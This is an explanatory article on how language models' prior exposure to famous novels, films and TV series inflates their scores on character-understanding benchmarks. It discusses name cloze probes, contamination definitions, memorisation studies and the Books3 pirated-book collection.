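# How familiarity with popular fiction inflates language models' scores on character-understanding tests

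## How a model can know a story without having its text

Researchers often measure how well large language models understand fictional characters by showing them scenes from novels, films and television series and asking about the people in them. These models learn mostly through pretraining, a long first stage in which they are trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts the usual contents of such collections into web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and other material. Popular fiction appears in the first three, both as original text and as discussion of it. When a test uses a famous story, a model may have learned the answer during pretraining, so its score reflects both how well it interprets the scene and what it had already learned about the story.

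### What the tests ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which lets researchers compare models by their scores. The benchmarks discussed here test character understanding, which means working out from a story who the characters are, what they are like, what they want and how they relate to one another. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) gathers six of them with varied tasks, including matching mentions to characters in film scripts, detecting people's roles in a crime series and summarising a television episode.

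An invented scene can illustrate three common kinds of question. Two sisters, Ilse and Marta, run a ferry. One evening, one of them says that the cash box is four crowns short and that she has counted it twice. The other answers, "I lent it to Piet. He would have been ashamed to ask you."

For a speaker-guessing question, the test writer replaces the sisters' names with P0 and P1 and asks which sister is which. Nothing in the ferry scene identifies them, so a reader needs the earlier chapters, in which, say, Ilse keeps the accounts and Marta forgets to charge the neighbours. *TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of this form, built from the scripts of five series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Annotators recorded the evidence that identified each speaker, and more than 60% of cases depended on what the characters had been through before. The benchmark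 therefore also supplies the preceding scenes.

A personality question might ask whether Marta is generous, vain, timid or cruel. A motive question might ask why she didn't tell Ilse about the loan, with "to spare Piet embarrassment" as one of four options. *EvolvTrip* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions similar to the motive question, about literary characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and desires.

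### Familiarity, direct inclusion and the routes between them

Familiarity is whatever a model knows about a work before the test, from any source. Direct inclusion is much narrower and means that the training data contain the test items themselves or the exact text from which the test writer drew them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) draw a related distinction for exam-style benchmarks between scraped copies of the benchmark's files and the blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups that preserve a problem's structure. The second category is far larger for fiction, because people write about famous characters for reasons unrelated to any exam. For example, a fan's essay on Marta's kindness contains the answer to the personality question.

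Even if a developer deletes every match for the test items from the training data, the model will still be familiar with the story. Outsiders usually cannot search the data. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on passages from 571 works of fiction. They conceded that nobody outside OpenAI could establish whether the books were in the training data, and added: "Mere familiarity, however, is enough to contaminate test data."

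Chang and colleagues also searched the open web for ten-word strings from random passages of books, and listed the sites that most often held the copyrighted passages. Some of these sites, such as archive.org, can hold whole books. Others carry only fragments. Goodreads and Amazon have them in readers' reviews and favourite quotations, Course Hero and Quizlet in students' notes and flashcards, and LitCharts in study guides that summarise a novel chapter by chapter. For a test of character understanding, a study guide may well be more useful than the novel, because its writer states outright what the novelist leaves readers to infer, such as a character's generosity, and so gives the answer to the test question.

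This also happens with television. *SummScreen* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2021) pairs fan-posted online transcripts of about 26,900 episodes with recaps, some of them from Wikipedia and the fan-curated database TVMaze. In one example, from *The Big Bang Theory*, two characters play a board game and never mention enjoying it, but the recap states that they are happy playing until their girlfriends object. The recap's writer had already made the inference that a character test calls for.

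Films leave similar traces. *CREATIVESUMM* (2022) describes a corpus of 1,276 screenplays, crawled from websites and paired with summaries that users wrote. Fan wikis hold cast lists and character biographies. Sang and colleagues used the cast lists on Fandom, which hosts such wikis, to decide who counted as a main character. A film adapted from a novel attracts its own reviews, recaps and scripts, and a model can learn the novel's plot from those, along with whatever the film-makers changed. Amateurs also write fan fiction, which tells new stories about existing characters. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) drew 5.8 million such stories, set in more than 10,000 fictional worlds, from a single website.

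A series transcript in the training data counts as direct inclusion if the test writer took the scenes from that transcript, but it contributes only familiarity if the test uses the novel behind the series. The full text still matters. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, found that a book's presence in a pirated collection improved models' recall of it, more so for less popular books.

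### Memory for wording and memory for meaning

A model need not retain any of this as sentences. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain human memory and reasoning, holds that people store two records of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace holds surface detail such as the exact words, and the gist trace holds the meaning. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of someone who reads the words "pine", "oak" and "willow". Verbatim memory lets that person reject "maple" because it was not on the list. Gist memory retains only that the list named some trees, so "maple" feels right. People also lose access to the verbatim trace sooner.

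Jiang and Ferraro borrowed the terms "verbatim memory" and "gist memory" to describe two styles of recall in language models, without making any claim about the underlying mechanisms. Verbatim memory is recall of exact wording, which researchers commonly test by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Gist memory is recall of plot, traits and relationships without the wording.

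According to *FictionalQA* (2025), models very often learn a fact from training documents without memorising any of those documents word for word. Memorising exact text is harder. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training the open Pythia models on data with planted sequences and found that a sequence had to recur a non-trivial number of times before a model could reproduce it. This difference probably matters a good deal for fiction. Few passages outside the famous ones recur online in identical form, but reviewers, students and fans retell the same plot in hundreds of different wordings.

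Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from the title and author alone. They compared the summaries with Wikipedia's plot summaries using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Summaries from the title and author scored about 3.6, and summaries from the full text about 4.2. Human-written summaries of different novels, which should share almost nothing, scored 1.2 against each other. The models were evidently not reciting Wikipedia, but they may have been reciting another source. BLEU also does not measure whether the summaries from the title and author were accurate.

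### Three ways to an answer

If the ferry story were as famous as *Pride and Prejudice*, a model could answer the questions correctly in at least three ways without working anything out from the scene.

A model could recognise the passage and then recall a fact about it. Chang and colleagues suggest this for a different task, guessing a novel's year of publication from an extract. The model may identify the extract as *Pride and Prejudice* and retrieve the date it has learned for that book. In the ferry scene, the model would identify the episode from the four missing crowns and recall that Marta lent the money. Removing the names does not prevent this, because the events remain.

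A model could also answer from the question alone. "Why did Marta hide the loan to Piet from Ilse?" contains three names and an event, which is enough for a model with gist memory of the plot. Researchers check for this with a closed-book test, in which they give the model the questions without the story.

The last way is to associate a character's name with certain traits. If most of what people have written about Marta describes her as kind, a model can choose "generous" for any scene in which her name appears. This is the crudest of the three ways, and it produces mistakes when a character behaves unusually. Name replacement, which swaps the characters' names for others, weakens it most directly.

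### Two definitions of contamination

Whether this counts as contamination depends on the definition, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified one. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) describe the two main definitions. Under the traditional one, contamination occurs when information from the benchmark enters training, which for language models usually means that the training data contained test items or close equivalents. They instead define a score as contaminated if it is artificially high and does not carry over to other tests of the same task, however the model achieved it. They argue that the presence of test items in training data does not establish whether a score is misleading, and that internet-scale training data contain examples of almost every task anyway.

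*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded equivalents of test items were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such equivalents raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on a control benchmark stayed about the same.

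Dekoninck and colleagues measure contamination by its effect on scores. They compare a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a similar reference benchmark, using other models to correct for any difference in difficulty. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Judging by the other models, it should score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

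The choice of reference determines what the comparison can detect. Dekoninck and colleagues describe three references: the same items reworded, new items of the same sort, and a different benchmark for the same task. All three could miss familiarity with fiction. A model that has learned the plot of *Emma* can use it however a question is phrased, will do well on new questions about *Emma*, and will do well on another benchmark if that one also uses famous novels. The reference therefore has to use stories the model has not learned. The correction for difficulty can also hide familiarity, because it compares a model with its peers. If every model has learned the plot of *Emma*, their shared advantage makes the benchmark look easy, and the correction removes that advantage from the result.

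For fiction, it makes sense to define contamination as any earlier exposure that raises a test score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. That ability is hard to isolate. Jiang and Ferraro point out that understanding a story properly draws on background knowledge, so the aim should be to limit memory rather than eliminate it, and a human fan of *Friends* also guesses speakers partly from memory. Familiarity is fine if somebody only wants a model that can discuss *Friends*, but it becomes contamination when the same score is used as evidence of how the model would handle a manuscript nobody has read.

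### How much a known story adds

A little algebra gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let k be the share of test items the model already knows, and r its accuracy on the remaining items, where it has to read. If it always answers known items correctly, its score is

score = k + (1 − k)r.

Without familiarity the score would be r, so the inflation is the difference between the two, k(1 − r).

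A closed-book test gives an estimate of k. With the story withheld, the model still answers the known items and guesses at the others. If guessing succeeds at rate g, the closed-book score is c = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

k = (c − g) / (1 − g).

If each question has four options, g is 25%, and a closed-book score of 40% gives a k of 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. The model knows a fifth of the items, and the other half of its closed-book score comes from guessing. If r is 60%, the full score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%, so familiarity has inflated it by 8 points. A better reader gains less from the same knowledge. If r is 90%, the inflation is only 2 points, because the model would have got most of the known items right anyway.

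The closed-book figure is realistic. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked three models four-option questions about old films, giving them only each film's title and year. GPT 5.5 answered 38.8% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 40.7%. The formula converts these scores to known shares of 18% to 21%.

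The calculation depends on assumptions that real tests only roughly meet. It assumes that the known items are no easier than the others. If they come from famous scenes with an obvious meaning, and the model would have read 80% of them correctly without already knowing them, the inflation in the example falls from 8 points to 4. The calculation also assumes that the model either knows an item or does not. If a vague memory let the model rule out two of the four options on every question, it would score 50% closed-book, and the formula would count a third of the items as known when the model fully knew none. Poorly written wrong options have a similar effect, since a model can reject them by common sense and score above 25% with no knowledge of the story.

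A closed-book test can also err in the other direction. It misses memories that surface only when the model is given the passage, so k comes out too low. Speaker guessing is the extreme case, because without the scene there is no question to ask. For tasks like that, researchers have to leave the passage in place and either replace the names or use name cloze, which hides the only name in a short extract and asks the model to supply it.

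## Guessing the missing name in 571 novels

Chang and colleagues devised name cloze in 2023 to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned. They work in cultural analytics, which studies literature by measuring large numbers of texts, and researchers in the field had begun using language models to do the measuring. The study became a standard reference for the warning against testing models on famous fiction, although none of its experiments asked a model to interpret a character.

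### How the probe works

The researchers assembled 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020. The set includes classics from before 1923, Pulitzer nominees, bestsellers, novels by Black authors, anglophone fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and genre fiction such as horror and romance. They ran BookNLP, a program that finds names in novels, on every book and collected the passages of 40 to 60 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) that contained one character's name and no other name of any kind. They then drew 100 of these passages at random from each book, leaving out books that had fewer than 100.

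They then blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training, that the answer was a single proper name, and that it had to guess even if uncertain. They also included two solved examples to show the format. A book's score is the percentage of its 100 blanks that the model filled correctly.

One of the passages comes from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. After heavy rain, a man whose name is missing goes out to the farm with his family, carrying seed-yams, hoes and machetes, to begin planting. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo".

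In principle, a reader who doesn't know the book can't work out the missing name from the passage. One of the researchers tried the task using only the information in the passages and got 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%. BERT, an older language model, scored close to zero on almost every book, so ordinary word prediction doesn't help much either. The one conspicuous exception was *Fifty Shades of Grey*, at 13%, and the researchers found that novel in BookCorpus, a collection that formed part of BERT's training data. This is a useful check on the probe because they couldn't inspect the training data of ChatGPT or GPT-4.

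### A few books known well, most hardly at all

GPT-4 filled 98% of the blanks in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and ChatGPT 82%. GPT-4's next-highest scores were 76% on the first *Harry Potter* novel, 74% on *The Scarlet Letter* and 70% on *Emma*. Among books still in copyright, it filled 57% of the blanks in *1984* and 51% in *The Fellowship of the Ring*. Its scores then drop quickly, to 7% on *Bridget Jones's Diary*, fiftieth on the list of in-copyright books.

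The averages by category, from Chang and colleagues, are very uneven:

| Category | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classics from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
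| Global anglophone fiction | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the experiment with models whose weights anyone can download. They reused the English passages and built a matching set from 575 French books. Over all the English books, GPT-4 had averaged 6.81% and ChatGPT 2.51%. The models from the French company Mistral averaged just under 1%, and Llama 2, Pythia and Olmo scored between 0.01% and 0.27%, which is worse than answering "Mary" every time. The pattern was still similar to the earlier one. Most books scored about zero, a few scored much higher (*Alice* was highest for nearly every model), and the Mistral models did best on science fiction, fantasy and the old classics.

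CamemBERT, an older model trained only on French, scored highest on the French books. Even in children's literature, its best category, it filled 1% of the blanks correctly, or 4.8% when the researchers accepted any of its top five guesses. Scores were again higher for books out of copyright than for books in copyright, but the gap was smaller than in English. Because the scores are so low, the French results confirm little more than the direction of the effect.

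To test whether the open models had misunderstood the task, Zhang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B extra training on name cloze items from out-of-copyright books. Its average rose only from 0.83% to 0.89%, so a misunderstood prompt was not the main problem.

Size is a more likely explanation. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, ran name cloze on 20 well-known books and found that accuracy on the English text rose from 8.5% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 33.1% for the version with 405 billion. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, found the relationship regular enough to estimate a model's size from how well it predicts the next word of *Alice in Wonderland* and similar texts. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from size within the Pythia or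 Mistral families, but the scores were so close to zero that a benefit would have been hard to detect. The 2023 percentages therefore apply only to the models tested, and a larger model may score much higher on the same books.

The extreme unevenness between books also appears in a stricter test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely a model was to continue a passage in the book's exact words. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984*. The researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel that was also in its training data.

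### Popularity as the common cause

To see why GPT-4 knew some books much better than others, Chang and colleagues used the results of their web searches for ten strings of ten words from each book. They compared the books' ranking by number of exact matches with their ranking by name cloze score, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With Google's counts, the correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, and 0.37 for later ones. Bing and C4, a large public collection of web text, gave similar figures.

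The correlation is weaker for later books partly because few copies of them are online. Strings from *Alice* returned 2,590 results on average, while strings from *A Game of Thrones* returned 41. Copyright doesn't always keep the number down, though, since strings from the first *Harry Potter* novel averaged 3,074.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a book's popularity leads both to copies on the web and to memorisation, rather than the web copies causing the memorisation. *Moby Dick* is widely read, so university libraries hold many copies, training collections may include it several times, scholars quote it in journals that search engines don't index, and the web is full of extracts and complete texts. The common cause would be something like the number of times people have read the book, which nobody can observe. They offer this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

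The correlation has held up reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 for Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, and close to 0.1 for Llama 2, which filled so few blanks that there was hardly a ranking to compare. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports a significant correlation between measures of a book's popularity and how much of its text models could reproduce verbatim.

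If popularity is the common cause, the number of web matches for a book roughly indicates how familiar a model will be with it, but not whether the model learned from the novel, from quotations or from discussion. Popularity also affects which novels appear in tests, because test writers tend to choose ones that readers and annotators already know. Those are the novels the model is most familiar with, so Chang and colleagues warn against using its performance on *Alice*, *Harry Potter* or *Pride and Prejudice* to predict its general performance.

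### Dating a novel and timing a scene

A high name cloze score shows that a model knows a book. Chang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether that knowledge also raises the model's score on other tasks. In both, they ranked the books by GPT-4's name cloze score and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth, about 57 books each.

The first task was to estimate a book's year of publication from a random 250-word passage. Scholars do this for works whose date of composition is unknown or disputed, usually relying on evidence in the language. A mention of an aeroplane, for example, rules out the eighteenth century. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books most familiar to the model and 14.5 years for the least familiar tenth. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years, and it declined to answer more often for less familiar books.

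The two groups differ in more than familiarity, since the top one contains many old classics. But an average error of 0.6 years is very hard to explain by good reading, because English prose doesn't change fast enough for 250 words to reveal their year. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognised the book and recalled its date, which is a much better explanation.

The second task asked how much time passes in the same passages. In one of the prompt's solved examples, a detective gets up, drinks two cups of coffee, shaves, showers, dresses and notices a car outside, and the answer is 75 minutes. For the real passages, the researchers estimated the durations themselves, without knowing which book or group a passage came from, and measured how well GPT-4's ranking of the durations agreed with theirs.

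The correlation was 0.50 for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth, but with so few passages the difference was not statistically significant. For the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46. Nearly all of the change came from the bottom group, whose correlation rose once it included the next tenth of books. Those added books were hardly more familiar to GPT-4, since most books scored near zero, so the original 0.27 was probably due to chance. Familiarity may still have had an effect, because the confidence intervals around the two later correlations are consistent with a real difference of roughly 0.25 in either direction.

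The two tasks differ in where the answer can be found. A novel's year of publication appears in encyclopedias, library catalogues and reviews, and a model that has learned it can give the same correct answer for every passage in the book. The time that passes in a scene is different for each passage, and hardly anyone has written it down, so a model could have memorized *The Big Sleep* and still have to work out how long the detective's morning takes. Familiarity might help a little, as Chang and colleagues note, because a reader who knows the whole book has a sense of its usual pace.

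Some questions about characters are in effect questions about facts, such as whether Emma Woodhouse is a snob, which study guides to *Emma* discuss at length. Others, such as what a minor character feels halfway through an obscure chapter, call for a judgement about a passage, which a model probably has to read to answer. The distinction is less clear for the best-known novels, because critics and students have also written at length about individual scenes, including what each character wants.

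### Why familiarity can be enough

Chang and colleagues remark that mere familiarity can contaminate test data, meaning that a model can come to know a book without having its full text and that this knowledge can raise its test score.

The dating results support both claims. The 250-word passages kept their names, so anyone who has read a plot summary can identify the novel from a passage that mentions Elizabeth and Mr Darcy, and the year is in the same encyclopedia article. Neither step requires having read any Jane Austen. The experiment on narrative time does not support the second claim. Familiarity is therefore enough to contaminate some tests, and the extent depends on their questions.

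Zhang and colleagues gathered more direct evidence for the first claim by testing a model at different stages of its training. They chose Olmo 7B because its developers released both its training data and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The researchers ran name cloze on 14 checkpoints for four novels. The two out-of-copyright novels were the famous *Pride and Prejudice* and the less quoted *The Mysteries of Udolpho*. The two in copyright were the widely quoted *The Silmarillion* and the less quoted *The Chosen*.

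Scores for the two older novels jumped late in training, between steps 450,000 and 557,000. Zhang and colleagues think the model was then training on the full texts, since the description of the training data lists its literary collections last. Scores for the two copyrighted novels did not jump. Olmo was already filling a blank from *The Silmarillion* correctly at step 50,000, and its scores on both books stayed fairly steady from then on, with some extra correct answers towards the end. This pattern would be expected if it was learning from quotations and extracts scattered throughout the data. The researchers conclude that extracts alone can produce some memorisation, so a high name cloze score cannot prove that a developer trained on the whole book.

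This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from just four novels, Olmo filled so few blanks that one or two lucky guesses would alter the curve, and the researchers could not find a record of which documents the model had been trained on by each checkpoint. Cooper and colleagues report a cleaner case, though not from fiction. They tested Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a copyrighted book from the same pirated collection. Phi 4 could reproduce only a few short passages, all of them famous quotations that the book borrows from sources including the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably learned them elsewhere.

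### Names that turn up in the wrong book

Familiarity with one novel can also affect a model's answers about another. Chang and colleagues made two equally long lists of names, one distinctive of the books GPT-4 knew best and one of those it knew least, and compared how often each list's names appeared among its wrong guesses on the remaining books. Names from the best-known books appeared about four times as often, assuming the reported log ratio of 1.37 uses the natural logarithm. ChatGPT's figure was almost the same.

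Part of this may have nothing to do with memorisation. The least-known books probably include many of the global anglophone novels, whose characters' names would suit few of the other books, whereas a name from an English classic fits almost anywhere. But Zhang and colleagues found a case that this doesn't easily explain. Melkor, the main villain of *The Silmarillion*, is the correct answer for eight of the book's blanks, but ChatGPT never supplied his name. Four times it answered "Aragorn", the hero of Tolkien's more famous *The Lord of the Rings*, who was never the right answer. It had evidently linked the passages to Tolkien's world without having memorised them.

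### What the score misses

Aragorn was a wrong guess, but similar guesses are often right. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a book's main character was the right answer for 29.48% of the English blanks. A model that recognised every book and always named its main character would score more than four times GPT-4's average of 6.81%, without recalling any of the text.

Recognition is also easier than intended. Words such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles" are not names of people or places, so they remained in the *Harry Potter* passages, and BookNLP missed some real names, including "Voldemort". Hagrid's dialect is also a clue. Anyone who knows that *Things Fall Apart* is about a yam farmer called Okonkwo could fill the blank in the Achebe passage. *Alice* is an extreme case because its heroine is in nearly every scene. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the 2023 passages contain too many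 such common answers, and they balanced the names in their own set.

In other settings, a name may be easy to guess. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, describes using name cloze as one of five checks on whether six models already knew its stories. The researchers reviewed every flagged result by hand and found that none came from real memory of the text, and that some came from names any model would guess.

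Zhang and colleagues tried an alternative that relies less on names, giving ChatGPT ten tokens from a passage and counting how many of the next ten it reproduced. On the same four novels, the results correlated with name cloze at 0.77. However, *The Silmarillion* scored lower than its name cloze result would suggest, which is consistent with ChatGPT having guessed names from Tolkien's cast in that test. An unpublished manuscript scored 0.005, compared with 0.038 for the lowest-scoring of the four novels.

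A stricter test of wording does not fix the opposite error, which matters more for character understanding. Name cloze does not detect gist memory unless the passage happens to identify the book. Suppose a model has learned the plot of the previous section's ferry story from a study guide, with Ilse, Marta and the loan to Piet, and is then given this passage: "She set the box back on its shelf and was out on the landing before ___ had finished with the ropes." Nothing in the sentence identifies the book or the person handling the ropes, so the model fails name cloze. It then correctly answers a test question about why Marta hid the loan.

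GPT-4 correctly filled only 9% of the blanks in Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and 7% in Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*, though it almost certainly knew what happens in both, which are among the most taught American novels. Chang and colleagues compared the best-known books with the least-known ones, and the second group may also have included novels that GPT-4 knew in outline. That would make the effect of familiarity look smaller than it is.

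Jia and Nagaraj later applied the probe to books inside and outside a pirated collection, and *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) reuses both the probe and the 2023 web counts. The copyright scholar Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to treating the probe as a measure of a model's general performance, because recalling one hidden name from a short passage is a very narrow skill.

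Srivastava and colleagues show that a different test can detect much more familiarity with a book. On the English text of their 20 books, GPT-4o filled in 38.6% of the blanks correctly on name cloze. On source identification, where the model sees a passage and has to name its title and author, it was right 92.3% of the time. Neither score is due to chance, since on books published in 2024 the models as a group scored 1.5% on name cloze and about 0.1% on source identification.

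The comparison is not quite fair, because the passages for source identification still contained the character's name. When the researchers masked the name, average accuracy across all their models fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. This drop matters for tests of character understanding because most of them, unlike name cloze, leave in the names, which are the strongest clue to which book a passage comes from.

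## Separating a book's text from talk about the book

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model learned about a novel from its full text or from what people wrote about it. But one large collection of pirated books has a public list of contents, which Jia and Nagaraj used to estimate how much better a model recalls a book when its full text is in a training collection.

### The Books3 natural experiment

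The programmer Shawn Presser compiled Books3 from a pirate library for training language models. It holds about 196,000 books, and Meta used it to train its Llama models. Jia and Nagaraj ran name cloze on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3.

Simply comparing the two groups of books would be misleading. People tend to pirate books that others want to read, and those books probably also attract more reviews, quotations and summaries. A model might score higher on them even if its developer had never used Books3.

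To get round this, Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication as an instrument, the economists' term for something that affects whether a book is in the collection but has no other effect on the model's score. Publication year is a candidate because Books3 covers some years much more heavily than others. Nearly 14% of its books come from 2013 and 2014, and the numbers fall sharply after 2018, probably because the pirate library was busiest in certain years. A book from 2014 therefore had a much better chance of inclusion than a book from 2022, whatever its merits.

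Some invented figures show how the calculation works. Say that 80% of the sampled books from one year are in Books3, against 20% from another year, and that a model fills 13.7% of the blanks in the first year's books and 12% in the second's. If inclusion is the only relevant difference between the years, a gap of 60 percentage points in inclusion has produced a gap of 1.7 points in accuracy. Including a book would then raise its score by 1.7 / 0.6, or about 2.8 points. The actual analysis applies the same logic to all the years at once, with these results:

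| Model | Average accuracy | Gain from inclusion | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | not significant |

The OpenAI models gain only two or three names per hundred passages, although their relative gains look large. On these estimates, GPT-3.5 Turbo would still fill 10% to 11% of the blanks in a book outside the collection.

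The models may not have learned those other names from talk about the books. Jia and Nagaraj obtained the text of every book they tested from LibGen, another pirate library, and Srivastava and colleagues point to court documents suggesting that Meta may have trained Llama models on LibGen. A book missing from Books3 may therefore have been in the training data anyway. The experiment measures the effect of adding one more source of the text, and that effect could be much smaller than the effect of having the text at all. Also, about 70% of the books with a listed genre were nonfiction, where the hidden name may belong to a real person who appears elsewhere in the training data.

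Training cutoffs can also bias estimates made with this instrument. If a model's training data ended in 2021, it could not have learned a 2022 book from any source, but the calculation would attribute this to the book's absence from Books3. Controlling for Goodreads reviews and ratings barely changed the estimates, though that would not fully correct for a cutoff. More reassuringly, accuracy was higher for books from 2011 to 2020 than for older or newer ones, and a cutoff cannot explain the gap with older books. However, other pirate libraries may have been busiest in the same years. Inclusion in Books3 probably does help, but some of the estimated gain may come from other collections.

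### Why inclusion matters less for popular books

Jia and Nagaraj divided the books into four groups by number of Goodreads reviews and found that the gain was larger for the less popular books. They argue that a model's training data already includes summaries, reviews and other derivative texts about popular books, so the full text adds little.

Prior knowledge of the books doesn't explain the result for the most popular ones, those with more than 1,000 reviews each, where inclusion appeared to lower the score. If the models already knew these books, the gain should shrink to about zero but not become negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this result puzzling.

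The instrument may be flawed here, because the very popular books from years with few titles in Books3 probably include many old classics. A comparison by year would then set recent bestsellers against novels that people have quoted, taught and copied for generations. Models would score higher on the classics for reasons unrelated to Books3, which would lower the estimated effect of inclusion. Jia and Nagaraj did not test this possibility.

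Popular books also have more copies online, which is a further problem for the explanation. A second copy contains every passage that a name cloze test takes from the book, whereas a review is unlikely to contain many of them. Sorting books by popularity therefore cannot separate the effect of copies from the effect of reviews.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated a book's text from discussion of the book experimentally. They trained models from scratch and inserted short passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books into the training data, choosing at random how many times each passage appeared, up to 256. They first removed any documents that matched the passages, so the models could learn the wording only from the inserted copies, while general discussion of the books remained in the data.

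The model with 1 billion parameters memorised both groups of books about equally well, and the one with 8 billion did only slightly better on the popular books. The researchers had expected this discussion to make the popular books easier to memorise. In small models, then, talk about a book hardly helps with memorising its exact wording, and the advantage of popular books probably comes mostly from repeated copies of their text. The result doesn't show whether the same talk teaches a model the plot.

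### Sag's objection

Jia and Nagaraj describe name cloze accuracy as a measure of model "performance". Sag objects that researchers introduced the test to detect memorisation, and that relabelling it does not make it a test of general skill. He considers understanding long documents, synthesising ideas and following instructions largely independent of the ability to supply a hidden name. Filling in a blank is also very close to what models do in pretraining, so he is not surprised that exposure to a text improves the result. A better instrument would not help, because even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect of Books3 on name cloze.

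Sag does accept that Books3 measurably affected what the models recall. This narrower finding is the one that matters for character tests, because a researcher checking whether a model has already been exposed to a novel doesn't need to measure its general skill.

His objection does show, however, that a 2.8-point gain in recalling names does not imply any gain on questions about characters' motives, which Jia and Nagaraj did not ask. The full text might help more with those questions than with names, since it covers minor characters whom study guides skip, or it might help less, since the guides already explain the major ones.

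### How much of a book a model can recite

Because Llama was trained on Books3, Cooper and colleagues could also measure exact recall directly. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave a model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. On a 2025 novel, published after Llama 3.1's training had ended, the 70-billion-parameter model passed the threshold only on boilerplate, such as the copyright notice, and on well-known quotations.

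Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of *Beloved*. It also generated a nearly exact copy of the entire *Harry Potter* novel from just the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", with minor help at the chapter breaks.

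Models of similar size differed greatly on the same book. DeepSeek V1 67B could reproduce about 4% of *The Alchemist* and Qwen 2.5 72B about 6%. Differences in training data may explain some of this, but not all. Among models trained on Books3, Llama 1 65B could reproduce 25% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B 91% and Pythia 12B 0.4%, at a stricter threshold of one in a hundred. Knowing that a novel was in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much of its wording a model has kept.

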